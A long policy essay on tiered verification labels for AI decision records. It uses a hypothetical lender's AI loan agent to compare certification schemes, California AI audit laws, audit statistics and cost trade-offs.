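ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI responsibly. The requirements cover matters such as auditors' knowledge of AI and the time they spend on each audit. A certifier accredited under ISO/IEC 42006 should be able to judge whether the lender has sensible procedures for its agent, but accreditation would not show that the certifier could replay an application or trace a loan record to the bureau.

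AEF-1 is closer to the work of testing models. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators, wrote it to set minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. Its main advantage is that evaluators know from their own work which restrictions cause trouble. But it is voluntary, and evaluators who write their own rules may be too easy on themselves.

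| Standard | What it helps the bank judge | What the bank still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Whether the auditor has sound procedures for checking claims | Whether its staff understand AI agents |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Whether a certifier can assess how the lender manages AI | Whether anyone has checked the records |
| AEF-1 | Whether an evaluator had acceptable terms for testing a model | Whether it also tested the lender's controls |

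Some organisations are combining the two kinds of expertise. Desai reports that the AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and a company called AIUC now offer a SOC 2 examination together with technical tests of AI agents, which AIUC repeats every quarter. Quarterly testing would suit the lender, whose agent changes versions more than once a year.

### Whether California's registry is premature

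The California Chamber of Commerce objected that AB 1405's registry of AI auditors is premature because auditors have no settled standards to follow. If nobody agrees on what a competent audit involves, the state has little basis for telling good auditors from bad ones, and customers may mistake a registration number for a sign of quality. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes AI systems as evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so any standard California adopted now could soon be out of date.

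The registry's supporters reply that auditors are already selling their services, and that the public should know who they are and how they work. A registered auditor must disclose its accreditations, the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. That information would help customers compare auditors even before the profession agrees on a single method. It might also speed up agreement, because researchers could see which methods auditors use.

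The supporters have the better argument on conduct, because a state doesn't need a technical standard to stop a consultancy from auditing its own logging system or to make an auditor keep its papers. The Chamber's argument is stronger on competence. AB 1405 requires audits to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so a registered auditor could use weak methods to audit reasoning records without clearly breaking the law.

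The timetable partly resolves the objection. Earlier drafts would have required auditors to enrol from January 2027, but the enacted law requires it only from 2029. California's criteria for designated verification organisations are due a year before that, although they will not bind every registered auditor. The registry must display a prominent notice that registration is not an endorsement. A bank that looked up the four candidates there would learn which standards each one applied, but would still have to ask whether anyone on each team had tested a loan agent.

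## Writing the definitions of the tiers

By the end of October the lender has a signed audit opinion and must decide what to print on its file. The short definitions of the three tiers are too loose. A lender that failed its audit could truthfully print "third-party audited", and one that hired a sister company to audit it could argue that the auditor was independent.

Other fields have had to write tighter rules, and four of their schemes are worth studying. However, all four label the security or legal compliance of a company, product or AI system rather than the reliability of a log of decisions.

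### Who checks what in four existing schemes

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the US defence department's scheme for contractors that handle sensitive government information. Its rules are in the Federal Register (2024). The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* lists the levels of STAR, which covers cloud and AI services. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 provides for security certificates for technology products and services. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements.

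| Scheme and step | Who checks | What the mark shows |
|---|---|---|
| CMMC Level 1 (Self) | The contractor, every year | The contractor says it meets 15 basic security requirements. |
| CMMC Level 2 (Self) | The contractor, every three years | The contractor says it meets 110 requirements. |
| CMMC Level 2 (C3PAO) | An authorised outside assessor, every three years | The assessor found that the contractor meets the same 110. |
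| CMMC Level 3 (DIBCAC) | Government assessors, every three years | The contractor also meets 24 tougher requirements. |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | The company | The company has published answers to a questionnaire about its AI controls. |
| STAR for AI Level 1, "Valid-AI-ted" | An automated scoring service | The answers earned a passing score. |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | An outside certifier or accountant | An outside body has assessed the company's management system or controls. |
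| EU Cybersecurity Act, basic | The manufacturer, where the rules for that product allow it, or an outside body | Somebody has at least reviewed the technical documents. |
| EU Cybersecurity Act, substantial | An accredited outside body | The body has looked for publicly known vulnerabilities and tested the security functions. |
| EU Cybersecurity Act, high | A national authority, or a body acting with its approval | Testers have also tried to break in as skilled attackers would. |
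| EU AI Act, internal control | The developer | The developer declares that the system meets the Act's requirements. |
| EU AI Act, notified body | An outside body designated by a national authority | The body has approved the developer's quality system and technical documents. |

CMMC is the clearest about who did the checking, because its labels include the checker. NASA SEWP, a US government purchasing programme, explains that Level 2 (Self) and Level 2 (C3PAO) have the same 110 requirements and differ only in how compliance is verified. If LOGZONE's perfect score of 110 had always appeared with "(Self)" after it, readers could have seen that it was not an assessor's finding.

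The AI Act's CE mark is much less clear. Under Article 43, most standalone high-risk systems go through internal control, including those that assess creditworthiness, such as the lender's agent. Some biometric systems need a notified body, and AI built into products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products. Systems carry a CE mark whether they go through internal control or a notified body, and the visible difference is the notified body's identification number beside the mark. Few loan applicants would notice that the number was missing. Hillier describes the Act as leaving verification to national authorities and self-attestation, which is about right for the lender's agent but leaves out the notified bodies.

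The Cybersecurity Act has a similar gap at its lowest level. The word "basic" indicates how deep the check went, but a reader has to look at the type of document to learn who did it. A manufacturer that assesses itself issues a "statement of conformity", while an outside body issues a "certificate".

STAR's automated badge is the easiest of these marks to misread, partly because its name sounds like "validated". The Cloud Security Alliance explains that an AI-driven service scores the company's self-assessment against benchmarks for completeness and other qualities. The service can catch a vague answer, but it can't check whether a control described in a good answer exists. *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* lists a "STAR for AI Level 1 certification" among the benefits of this route, although it also makes clear that no third party audits anything. ISO/IEC reserve the word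 "certification" for a third party's statement. The lender would make the same mistake if it had a model read its log and then printed "AI-validated".

### How long the labels last, and why one was suspended

How long a STAR label is valid depends on the evidence behind it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a self-assessment lasts one year, and a certification lasts three years with a check every year. For labels based on an accountant's SOC 2 report, the Alliance's *Why Your Cloud Services Need the CSA STAR Registry Listing* gives a period of 12 months if the accountant tested how the controls worked over a period of time (type 2), and six months if the accountant looked at them on a single date (type 1).

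STAR's public registry marks a self-assessment as "Deprecated" when the company hasn't updated it for a year. One example is the Cloud Security Alliance's listing *CSMS Charging Station Management System*, whose self-assessment dates from November 2024. A note beside the label says that the mark does not necessarily indicate non-compliance. This is a good model for expired labels in general, because a record can be old and still be accurate.

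CMMC's Level 2 and Level 3 statuses last three years, but a senior official of the contractor has to affirm every year that it still complies. Under the contracting rules in the Federal Register (2025), a status also counts as "current" only if there have been no changes in compliance. A contractor that falls slightly short can get a conditional status, which expires unless it fixes the gaps within 180 days.

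Phase II of CMMC, due on November 10, 2026, would have made outside assessments a much more common condition of contracts. The Department of War (the defence department's current name) suspended it on July 13, as announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that officials were told to take Level 2 (C3PAO) and Level 3 requirements out of new solicitations. According to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses.

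SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses from contractors and that over half supported the pause, which is unsurprising because contractors pay for the assessments. Davies also wanted the scheme to depend less on assessments at a single point in time. For now the department relies on self-assessments and government-led evaluations. Its task force outlined short- and medium-term reforms in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

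The same problem could arise with AI records. The audit of the lender's log cost $140,000, which is 0.07% of a $200 million loan sale but would be 35% of the $400,000 trial purchase. If every buyer insisted on audited records, small sales would stop unless someone developed a much cheaper audit. A workable scheme therefore needs a self-reported tier that honest companies can use without embarrassment.

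### The three tiers defined

The definitions below are a proposal. No law or standard contains them, though several of their parts come from existing schemes.

| | Unverified | Self-reported | Third-party audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for entry | None. Every record starts here. | The developer or operator makes a declaration that names a responsible person, gives its scope, method, date and system version, promises to keep evidence and correct mistakes, and carries a penalty if false. | An identified party is already answerable for the record. An independent and competent auditor then examines the record itself against written criteria and signs a conclusion. |
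| Evidence to keep | Anything that shows where the record came from | The original records, the declaration and the results of any checks, for as long as people may rely on them | The same evidence, with hashes of it lodged with the auditor, and the auditor's working papers |
| Who may assign it | Anyone | The developer or operator | Only the auditor |
| What it means | Nobody answerable stands behind the record. | A named party states that the listed claims are true and will lose something if they are false. | An independent auditor examined the listed claims and reached the stated conclusion. |
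| What it does not mean | That the record is false | That anyone independent has looked at the record | That every entry is correct, that unlisted claims are true or that the system is safe |

The meaning of "third party" comes from ISO/IEC's standard, and some of the conditions for a self-report come from California's SB 53. Three more rules come from CMMC. Its outside assessors enter the results in the government's database themselves, so a contractor can't alter them first to look better. Even a contractor that has passed an outside assessment must make its own affirmation, so it remains accountable. Contractors must also hash the evidence they showed an outside assessor and keep that evidence for six years, and the assessor uploads the hashes.

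The rest is new, including the rules that every record starts as "unverified" and that a record moving down falls to the highest tier whose conditions it still meets. For example, if the auditor withdrew its opinion on the lender's log, Hollis's declaration would still stand, so the log would become self-reported. If the lender then disowned the declaration, the log would become unverified.

### Records that don't fit neatly

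Suppose the auditor had examined only April's records. The lender should then split the file and label April as audited and the other two months as self-reported. In fact, the auditor sampled at random from the whole quarter, so its conclusion covers all 1,000,000 records even though it traced only about one in a thousand by hand. But the audit allowed for an error rate of up to 1%, so an applicant who receives a single record should also learn whether the auditor traced it.

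An audit can also cover only some of a record's claims. The lender's auditor examined accuracy and completeness but not whether the lending policy was sound. Under Hillier's draft, a company that falls short in one of the eight areas can't claim conformance at all. That rule is easy for readers to follow, but if it were applied to records, the lender would get no credit for a careful audit of accuracy just because nobody had audited the policy. It seems better to give each claim its own tier.

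The outside laboratory's test of the agent, described earlier as fitting no tier, needs its own label, such as "third-party reported, not audited". The laboratory's report should meet the same conditions as a self-report, including the penalty for a false statement. The laboratory can't move its test to the audited tier by signing it again, because it would be checking its own work. The same label suits an expert's report authenticating a leaked spreadsheet. The expert is answerable for that report, but the spreadsheet itself stays unverified.

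The auditee's word doesn't become audited evidence when an auditor signs the report. Every audit depends on some statements that nobody checks, so excluding every record that relies on one would leave no audited records. A practical test is whether the conclusion would still hold if the statement were false. The finding that the logged reasoning text is raw and complete would still hold if the auditee had lied about the model's training, because the auditor captured the text directly. A finding that the agent ignores neighbourhoods, based on their absence from its reasoning, would not hold, since training might have taught the model to leave them out. That finding should be labelled as self-reported, even in a signed audit report.

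A lender whose records fail an audit can still describe them as "third-party audited". If the auditor had found 3% of the records wrong, that label would be true but thoroughly misleading. The label must therefore include the conclusion, as in "third-party audited: failed on accuracy". The auditor should also announce the audit before it starts, so that the lender cannot hide a failure by going back to "self-reported" and leaving the audit out. CMMC has a comparable rule, under which a government assessment that finds a contractor non-compliant takes precedence over any status the contractor already holds.

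CMMC is also fair to the contractor. If new evidence turns up, an assessor may reconsider a failed requirement for up to ten business days after the assessment, as long as the findings report has not been delivered. A contractor with conditional status that later fixes its gaps needs to have only those gaps checked. A lender that corrected its 3% of wrong records should get the same treatment.

If the auditor reaches no conclusion because the lender withheld evidence, the records stay self-reported, with a note that an auditor tried to audit them but could not finish.

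A review by an affiliate is a first-party review, however strict it was. Affiliates include companies under the same ownership as the lender and companies owned by the firm that built the agent. Hillier similarly bars assessors that supplied, integrated or operate the AI systems in question, and calls for assessors to be independent of the companies behind the models or to declare and manage any dependence. An audit firm whose pension scheme owns a few of the lender's shares through an index fund is a harder case. Disqualifying it would rule out almost every large firm, so disclosure is probably enough. An audit firm owned by the bank would be independent of the lender but would share the bank's interest as a buyer, so its work is a second-party assessment. The bank can rely on it, but a supervisor reading the label should be able to see that the assessment is second-party.

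### Whether to split the audited tier

The argument for having more than one audited tier is strong. A limited-assurance auditor might mostly question staff and trace 30 records by hand. Even if all 30 were correct, this would only rule out error rates above about 10%. Hollis's staff traced 400 records and found two errors, which rules out rates above about 1.6%. The staff were not independent, but on accuracy alone a bank might reasonably prefer their self-report to the audit. A single audited tier hides how weak such an audit is, and gives the lender a reason to buy the cheapest audit that earns the label.

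With separate tiers, the file would belong to two at once, because the lender's auditor gave reasonable assurance on accuracy and limited assurance on deliberate falsification in one report. Splitting limited from reasonable assurance would also raise the number of tiers from three to four, and adding the four AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers would make eight. CMMC already has labels such as "Conditional Level 2 (C3PAO)", which mean little to an outsider.

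It seems best to keep three tiers and require the assurance level on the same line and in the same type size as the tier, as in "third-party audited (reasonable assurance)". Readers should treat an audit with no stated level as limited assurance. An auditor who did more work then has a reason to state the level, and one who did less gains nothing by omitting it. A bank that wants more can use the contract to require, for example, reasonable assurance on accuracy and completeness.

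### The label field by field

A reader needs the tier and the details that accompany it, and the lender's file shows how much difference those details make. Tarn Hill Audit is an invented name for the specialist firm that did the work.

| Field | Bad label | Good label | Where the field comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | Verified | Third-party audited (reasonable assurance) | New |
| Subject and version | Our lending AI | 1,000,000 decision records, 1 April to 30 June 2026, agent version 3.2, with corrections to 31 August; root hash attached | CMMC (scope) and Hillier (period) |
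| Claims covered | Blank | Accuracy and completeness of the records; reasoning text authentic, raw and complete | New |
| Claims not covered | Blank | Accuracy of the bureaus' files; soundness of the lending policy; true cause of any decision. Training history is self-reported. | New |
| Criteria | Industry best practice | Written criteria of 4 September 2026, attached; limits of 1% for wrong records and 0.1% for missing ones | CMMC, which names its requirements |
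| Auditor | Independent experts | Tarn Hill Audit, signed by its lead auditor; fixed fee, paid in advance by the lender | CMMC (names); the fee is new |
| Assurance level | Full | Reasonable, except limited on deliberate falsification | ISAE 3000 |
| Conclusion | Passed | No material error found; 60 applications from 9 April missing | CMMC and Hillier |
| Access refused | Blank | The developers of the agent and its model would not show their training settings. | Adapted from California's AB 1405 |
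| Date | 2026 | Signed 30 October 2026 | CMMC |
| Expiry | Blank | 30 June 2031 | STAR |
| Current status | Blank | Label number and a link to the auditor's status page | CMMC, STAR and Hillier |

The bank could not use any entry in the bad column to find out what was wrong with the file, though none is exactly a lie and Hollis could probably defend each one to an angry customer. "Full" is not an assurance level, and "industry best practice" could describe almost any criteria.

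Auditors should have to write "none" rather than leave a field blank. If "access refused" is blank, the reader can't tell whether the auditor saw everything or nobody filled in the form.

The status page is needed because nobody can update a label that has already been printed or emailed. CMMC gives every assessment a ten-character identifier, and STAR has its public registry. For a private sale, a page on the auditor's website would be enough, as long as the auditor is required to keep it running until the label expires.

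When a label should expire depends on what it covers. The records from April to June will not change, so their label can last as long as the evidence behind it. The lender promised to keep that evidence until 30 June 2031, two years after the last of these 36-month loans is due. After that, nobody could settle a dispute about the log, so the audited label should lapse. A claim about how the agent performs, such as its score of 97% on the made-up applications, goes out of date much faster. Twelve months is a reasonable maximum for a label on that kind of claim, and the label should expire sooner if there is a new version of the agent.

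### When the model changes

If the lender replaces version 3.2 of the agent with version 3.3, the old log keeps its label, because the update doesn't change what version 3.2 did in May. The 97% is still an audited score for version 3.2, but the lender can't use it to advertise version 3.3. The new version's records start as unverified and become self-reported when someone at the lender makes a declaration about them.

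The version number should cover the model, its instructions, its tools and its settings, and a change to any of them should count as an update, because the lender might be tempted to call a large change a small one. A change of use should count too, even if the software stays the same, because tests on $8,000 personal loans don't cover mortgages. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to look for policies that name triggers for a new audit, including updates, retraining and shifts in use.

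Some changes, such as a new font in the decline letter, are too trivial to matter. The lender's auditor could list in advance the changes that would leave the label valid. Similarly, the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, but changes that the developer planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

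A full audit after every update would be impractical. If the lender released a version every ten weeks and an audit took eight, each version would have an audited score for only its last two weeks. A one-week recheck, in which the auditor read the list of changes and repeated the main tests, would raise that to nine weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar mixture for frontier developers, with auditors periodically examining slow-moving matters such as governance in depth, reviewing major releases as they happen, and using automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest.

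The audited label on performance should lapse on the day of the update, not when the recheck finishes. A grace period like CMMC's 180 days would be too generous, because the agent could go through two versions before it ended. The audit report should also state the assumptions its findings depend on, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. For the lender, one assumption would be that the model provider hasn't changed the model behind version 3.2 without telling anyone. The lender's contract with the provider should require notice of such changes, since the lender may have no other way to find out about them.

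### Disputes and withdrawal

Anyone who relies on a label or is described in the records should be able to challenge it. The challenger would identify the disputed records or claim and give some evidence. The auditor would then have 15 working days to reply, the same period that Hollis allowed for corrections. If the evidence was credible and the matter was still unresolved after that, the status page would show the claim as disputed. Requiring credible evidence would stop a rival from keeping a label permanently in dispute by sending a complaint every month.

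One wrong record doesn't overturn a conclusion about a million records, but enough valid complaints can. If only one in 200 affected applicants complains, 50 valid complaints about errors in the log would suggest about 10,000 wrong records, which is the 1% limit. The auditor should set a number of complaints at which it will reopen the audit.

An auditor also has a reason to defend its own opinion, so a complaint that the auditor was careless or had a conflict of interest should go to somebody else, such as the body that accredited the auditor or a second firm that the bank chooses.

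| Status | When it applies | Effect | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superseded | A newer label covers the same records. | The old label stays readable and links to the new one. | Hillier |
| Expired | The expiry date has passed. | The record falls to the highest tier it still qualifies for. Expiry is not a finding that the record is wrong. | STAR for the explanation; the fall is new |
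| Disputed | A credible challenge is still open after 15 working days. | The tier stays, with a warning beside the challenged claim. | New |
| Withdrawn | The auditor can no longer stand behind its conclusion. | The label stays visible with the date and reason, and the record falls as above. | Hillier for the visible record; the fall is new |

The grounds for withdrawal in Hillier's draft include falsified evidence and undisclosed incidents. They should also include an undisclosed conflict of interest on the auditor's part. The auditor should be able to withdraw its opinion without the lender's consent, because a lender that had falsified evidence would refuse.

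The withdrawn label should stay visible because people may already have acted on it. If the auditor deleted the page, a bank that bought the loans in November could not show what it had relied on, and a later buyer might never learn that an audit had gone wrong. The auditor should also write to everyone who received the file. The lender has to give the auditor a list of these recipients when the audit starts, since a lender in trouble might be slow to hand it over.

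## What a regulator or user may conclude from each tier

How much checking a record needs depends on how someone plans to use it. An anonymous tip can justify a phone call, but even a signed audit opinion may not be enough to settle one person's complaint.

### A regulator choosing whom to inspect

Suppose a financial supervisor oversees 200 lenders that use AI agents and can inspect 20 of them a year. Self-reported records are good enough for choosing which lenders to inspect, because the inspectors will check the facts when they arrive. Even an unverified record, such as a leaked spreadsheet of loan decisions, can raise a lender's priority for inspection.

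The supervisor should ask every lender for the same few numbers, such as applications received, decisions made and errors found, and compare them with the credit bureaus' counts. A lender whose numbers don't match is an obvious candidate for a visit.

The supervisor should not treat a report of no errors as a good sign. Dana Hollis admitted to two errors in 400 records. A lender that reports none may have better records, or may not have looked for errors. If the supervisor visits only the lenders that admit errors, lenders will soon stop admitting them. Skipping every audited lender would also be unwise. The supervisor could choose 15 lenders by risk and draw the other five at random from the rest, audited or not. Over time, the supervisor would learn from the random visits how often the records in each tier are wrong.

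### An agency investigating an incident

Suppose that in November the agent sends approval letters to 900 people it had refused, and some of them sign contracts to buy cars. A regulator should act on the first credible report, whatever its tier, because more people may sign contracts while it waits.

No tier is enough to decide what went wrong or who was to blame. The agency should first order the lender to preserve its records and hand over a hash of the log the same day, so that any later edit would show. It should then get the mail company's copies of the letters, the model provider's bills and the software's change history, and interview the staff separately.

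The lender's audit covered April to June, not November. Even if it had covered November, 900 wrong letters would be only 0.09% of a million records, well within the 1% the lender was prepared to accept. A finding about a whole log is very weak evidence about one event. The agent's reasoning text is also only a lead, which the agency can test by replaying the applications.

### A company buying an AI product

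A credit union is thinking of buying the same agent, and the salesperson shows it the lender's audited log. The "audited" label is genuine, but an accurate log can record many bad decisions. For example, the lender's agent sometimes refuses applicants just under the limit because of an old late payment.

The Assembly privacy committee's July 2026 analysis of SB 813 gives a much older example. In the 1980s American Airlines supplied other airlines with a flight-booking program that always listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The program could have done this while showing every flight time and fare correctly.

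A self-reported test score is enough for a trial on old applications, where nobody's loan depends on the result. Before the agent decides real cases, the credit union should ask for an audited test of the current version on the kind of loan it offers. An audit of the records is not enough, because it does not audit the product itself. The credit union should also ask whether any earlier audit ended badly, and run the agent on a few hundred of its own past applications.

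### A person contesting an automated decision

The applicant in record 0417302 can use a self-reported record to start a complaint, because the lender has already stated its figures and its reason for refusing, and would find it hard to disown either.

The applicant should ask for the full record with any corrections, the bureau's original reply, and the hashes that prove the record was in the log. The applicant should also ask the lender to replay the application without the late payment, which would take the lender very little effort.

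The auditor's random sample from the full log had about a 0.03% chance of including this record, so the audit doesn't settle the complaint. Lenders can overlook this as easily as applicants, for example when a complaints team replies that "our records are independently audited".

### How much a pass is worth

An audit helps a reader only if the auditor is more likely to reject a wrong record than a sound one. Imagine 1,000 records from different companies, of which 20% are materially wrong. An auditor passes 90% of the sound records and 30% of the wrong ones:

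`sound records passed = 800 × 0.9 = 720`

`wrong records passed = 200 × 0.3 = 60`

`wrong share of passed records = 60 / (720 + 60) = 7.7%`

In this invented example, the audit cuts a reader's risk from 20% to 7.7%. The figures make it easy to see how the risk would change with other auditors.

| Auditor | Sound records passed | Wrong records passed | Share of passed records that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
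| Passes 90% of sound records and 5% of wrong ones | 720 | 10 | 1.4% |
| Passes 90% of sound records and 30% of wrong ones | 720 | 60 | 7.7% |
| Passes 90% of both | 720 | 180 | 20% |
| Passes everything | 800 | 200 | 20% |

A reader learns nothing about whether a record is accurate from an auditor who passes 90% of accurate records and 90% of inaccurate ones. This auditor rejects 100 of 1,000 records, which might look strict, but rejecting 100 at random would be just as informative.

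The error rate before the audit also matters. If only 1% of the records had been wrong, the auditor who passes 30% of wrong records would have cut that to about 0.3%. An unaudited record from an industry that makes few errors can therefore be more likely to be correct than an audited record from one that makes many.

Some real audits have been almost as uninformative as the worst cases in the table. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors failed 7% of plants on particulates when 59% were over the limit. Even if all those failures were deserved, 52 of every 93 plants that passed were over the limit. That is 56%, barely below the 59% for all plants, so a pass gave the regulator almost no information.

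Readers rarely know an auditor's pass rates. They can ask how many of its audits ended with a qualified or adverse conclusion, although a low number may only mean that its clients are careful. They would learn more from a test of whether the auditor catches planted errors. SB 813 does not require California's designated auditors to publish their pass rates.

### What readers make of limited assurance

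Even a careful auditor can mislead readers who don't understand how little work went into an audit. Researchers have studied this with company reports on subjects such as water use and bribery. The results may carry over to AI records, but not necessarily exactly.

*Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) compared 117 MBA students, standing in for ordinary investors, with 110 experienced auditors. Each participant read about a fictional electronics company's efforts to save water, along with an auditor's report that gave either limited or reasonable assurance. They then rated how confident they were that the information was fairly stated, accurate and complete.

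The students and auditors were roughly equally confident with reasonable assurance. The students were less confident with limited assurance, but still significantly more confident than the auditors.

The evidence for the gap is moderate. If the two groups had the same view of limited assurance, chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. The benchmark is auditors' opinions, which could also be wrong. But participants had to answer questions about the assurance level correctly before they could continue, so people who only glance at a label may understand it less well.

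Quick and Yalçin (2025), in *The Impact of Combating Bribery and Corruption Report Assurance*, found that financial analysts in Turkey also responded more favourably to reasonable assurance. They analysed 116 responses, after excluding people who failed a check on the experimental conditions. They describe earlier findings on assurance levels as mixed.

Longer explanations may not help much. Limited-assurance reports usually state that the auditor did less work than for reasonable assurance. *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels* (Low and Boo, 2012) found that when only the limited-assurance reports included this statement, only better-informed readers could tell the levels apart. *Communicating Assurance Using Practitioner-Customized Procedures* varied whether a report on greenhouse gas emissions listed a procedure considered essential for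 reasonable assurance. Readers' confidence didn't change significantly, even when the report explicitly excluded the procedure.

Printing "limited assurance" beside the tier is therefore necessary but probably not enough. Since people seem to get little from lists of procedures, the label should give the consequence in numbers:

A third-party auditor gave limited assurance on these records after tracing 30 of them, chosen at random, and finding no errors. As many as one record in ten could still be wrong.

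The equivalent for the lender's log would be "as many as one record in 100". This is only a suggestion, and whoever adopts it should first test it on people unfamiliar with auditing.

### Whether an audit should protect a company in court

SB 813 once offered companies substantial legal protection if private organisations certified their AI systems. The bill included this plan by March 2025, but it began as a proposal about how long occupational therapists should keep client records, according to CalMatters' version history.

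| Version | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. |
| Amendments agreed for the April 2025 hearing | The court presumes that a certified system's developer took due care, but contrary evidence can overcome this. |
| January 2026 | No presumption. |
| Enacted, September 2026 | An audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. |

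There is a decent argument for rewarding companies that undergo audits. Audits are expensive and can uncover embarrassing problems, so few companies will volunteer without a reward. Academics and civil society experts who supported the bill argued that it would encourage companies to meet up-to-date safety requirements, which independent experts could revise faster than a government agency could.

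In its April 2025 analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee was sceptical and suggested that winning customers' trust might be enough reward for getting certified. It also pointed out that the original defence would have protected anyone who used a certified system. A company could have put certified driving software in its cars, noticed serious faults, kept using it and owed nothing to the family of a pedestrian one of them killed. The committee also worried that certifiers would lower their standards to compete for clients. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier.

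The sums above illustrate the committee's worry. Of the 780 records that passed, 60 were wrong. If a pass brought immunity, it would also protect the companies behind those 60, whose records are the most likely to cause harm. Companies with something to hide would also pay extra for an auditor who passed nearly everything.

The presumption was a reasonable compromise in principle, but an injured person would have needed evidence against the developer, most of which is usually in the developer's own files.

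The Consumer Attorneys of California probably had the best argument, although its members earn money from lawsuits. It said courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. A careful developer therefore gets some credit for its audit without special protection, and an injured person can still show that the auditor missed something.

The enacted wording is close to that position. According to a Senate floor analysis, by January 2026 the bill was about a state commission on AI standards. The final law dropped the commission as well. Moses (2026) reports in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that the criteria for designating expert auditors are now due on May 1, 2027, earlier than the law requires, so companies may have to wait until then to benefit from the clause. The clause could also help the other side, since a bad audit result is presumably relevant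 too.

### How a government can check what companies report

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53 is a guide to making self-reports useful. Singer and colleagues see the law mainly as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, which works only if the evidence is sound.

Singer and colleagues highlight that California has to decide early which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the companies' safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. The level of detail matters because nobody can check a vague promise. Sorting matters because officials can't investigate everything, and the most polished report may not concern the most serious incident. Singer and colleagues also want a stronger supply of outside evaluators, and they want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents.

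The report's advice is sensible and draws on a lot of relevant experience. But it is not entirely disinterested, because people who worked or advised on the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports from developers under SB 53.

Officials can do some useful checks with the material they already get. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe the role of third parties in assessing catastrophic risks from a model (*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*). Officials could ask those third parties whether the description is fair. They could also compare companies' incident reports with accounts from victims and whistleblowers. Hugging Face, for example, knew about the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. Officials could also ask for the original logs for a random sample of incidents.

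People disagree about whether this is enough. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, quotes an earlier expert report to California that "transparency alone is insufficient", because tobacco companies misled the public despite the evidence. An early version of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits of large developers, with the results going to the Attorney General, but the final law left out this requirement.

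On November 18, California published recommendations for government-set safety standards and for independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would also expand incident reporting and gain the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. These are proposals, so for now a regulator in California should assume that nobody independent has checked a developer's report unless the report shows otherwise.

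### Small firms and the price of an audit

The lender's audit cost $140,000, or 14 cents for each of its million records. At the same total price, a small lender with 2,000 applications a quarter would pay $70 per application. It could probably negotiate a lower fee, but the work doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of records. To rule out an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the auditor would still have to trace about 280 records, compared with 299 for the large lender.

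Suppose 1% of each lender's records are wrong and each wrong record causes $1,500 of harm, perhaps because a borrower has to take a more expensive loan elsewhere.

| | Small lender | Large lender |
|---|---|---|
| Records in a quarter | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong records | 20 | 10,000 |
| Total harm | $30,000 | $15 million |
| Cost of an audit | $140,000 | $140,000 |

The small lender's audit would cost more than four times the harm it prevented, even if it led the lender to fix every error. The large lender's audit would be worthwhile if it prevented just 1% of the harm.

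Illinois requires audits only of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares start-ups an expense that might put them out of business, but revenue is a poor guide to how much harm a wrong record can do. If a clinic with 2,000 patients uses an AI agent to record drug doses, a single error could kill somebody.

Auditors are also scarce. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405. They had an interest in avoiding audits, but if they were even roughly right, forcing every small firm to hire an auditor would mostly raise auditors' fees.

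Small lenders could instead share the cost. If a regulator audited one in 20 of them each year, chosen at random, and all of them paid into a fund, each would pay about $7,000 a year. But a 5% chance of an audit is a weak deterrent. A lender that could gain $30,000 by hiding errors would lose money on average only if the penalty were more than $600,000. Many small lenders couldn't pay that, so the regulator would also need to follow up complaints.

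Reusing audits would help too. SB 813 directs California to accept, where practicable, companies' existing audits for similar requirements. If the agent's developer paid for one good audit of version 3.2, each small lender would only have to vouch for its own records.

For ordinary small loans, a signed self-report, free corrections for applicants and some chance of a random audit seem sufficient. A clinic should get an independent audit before its AI agent records any dose, however small.
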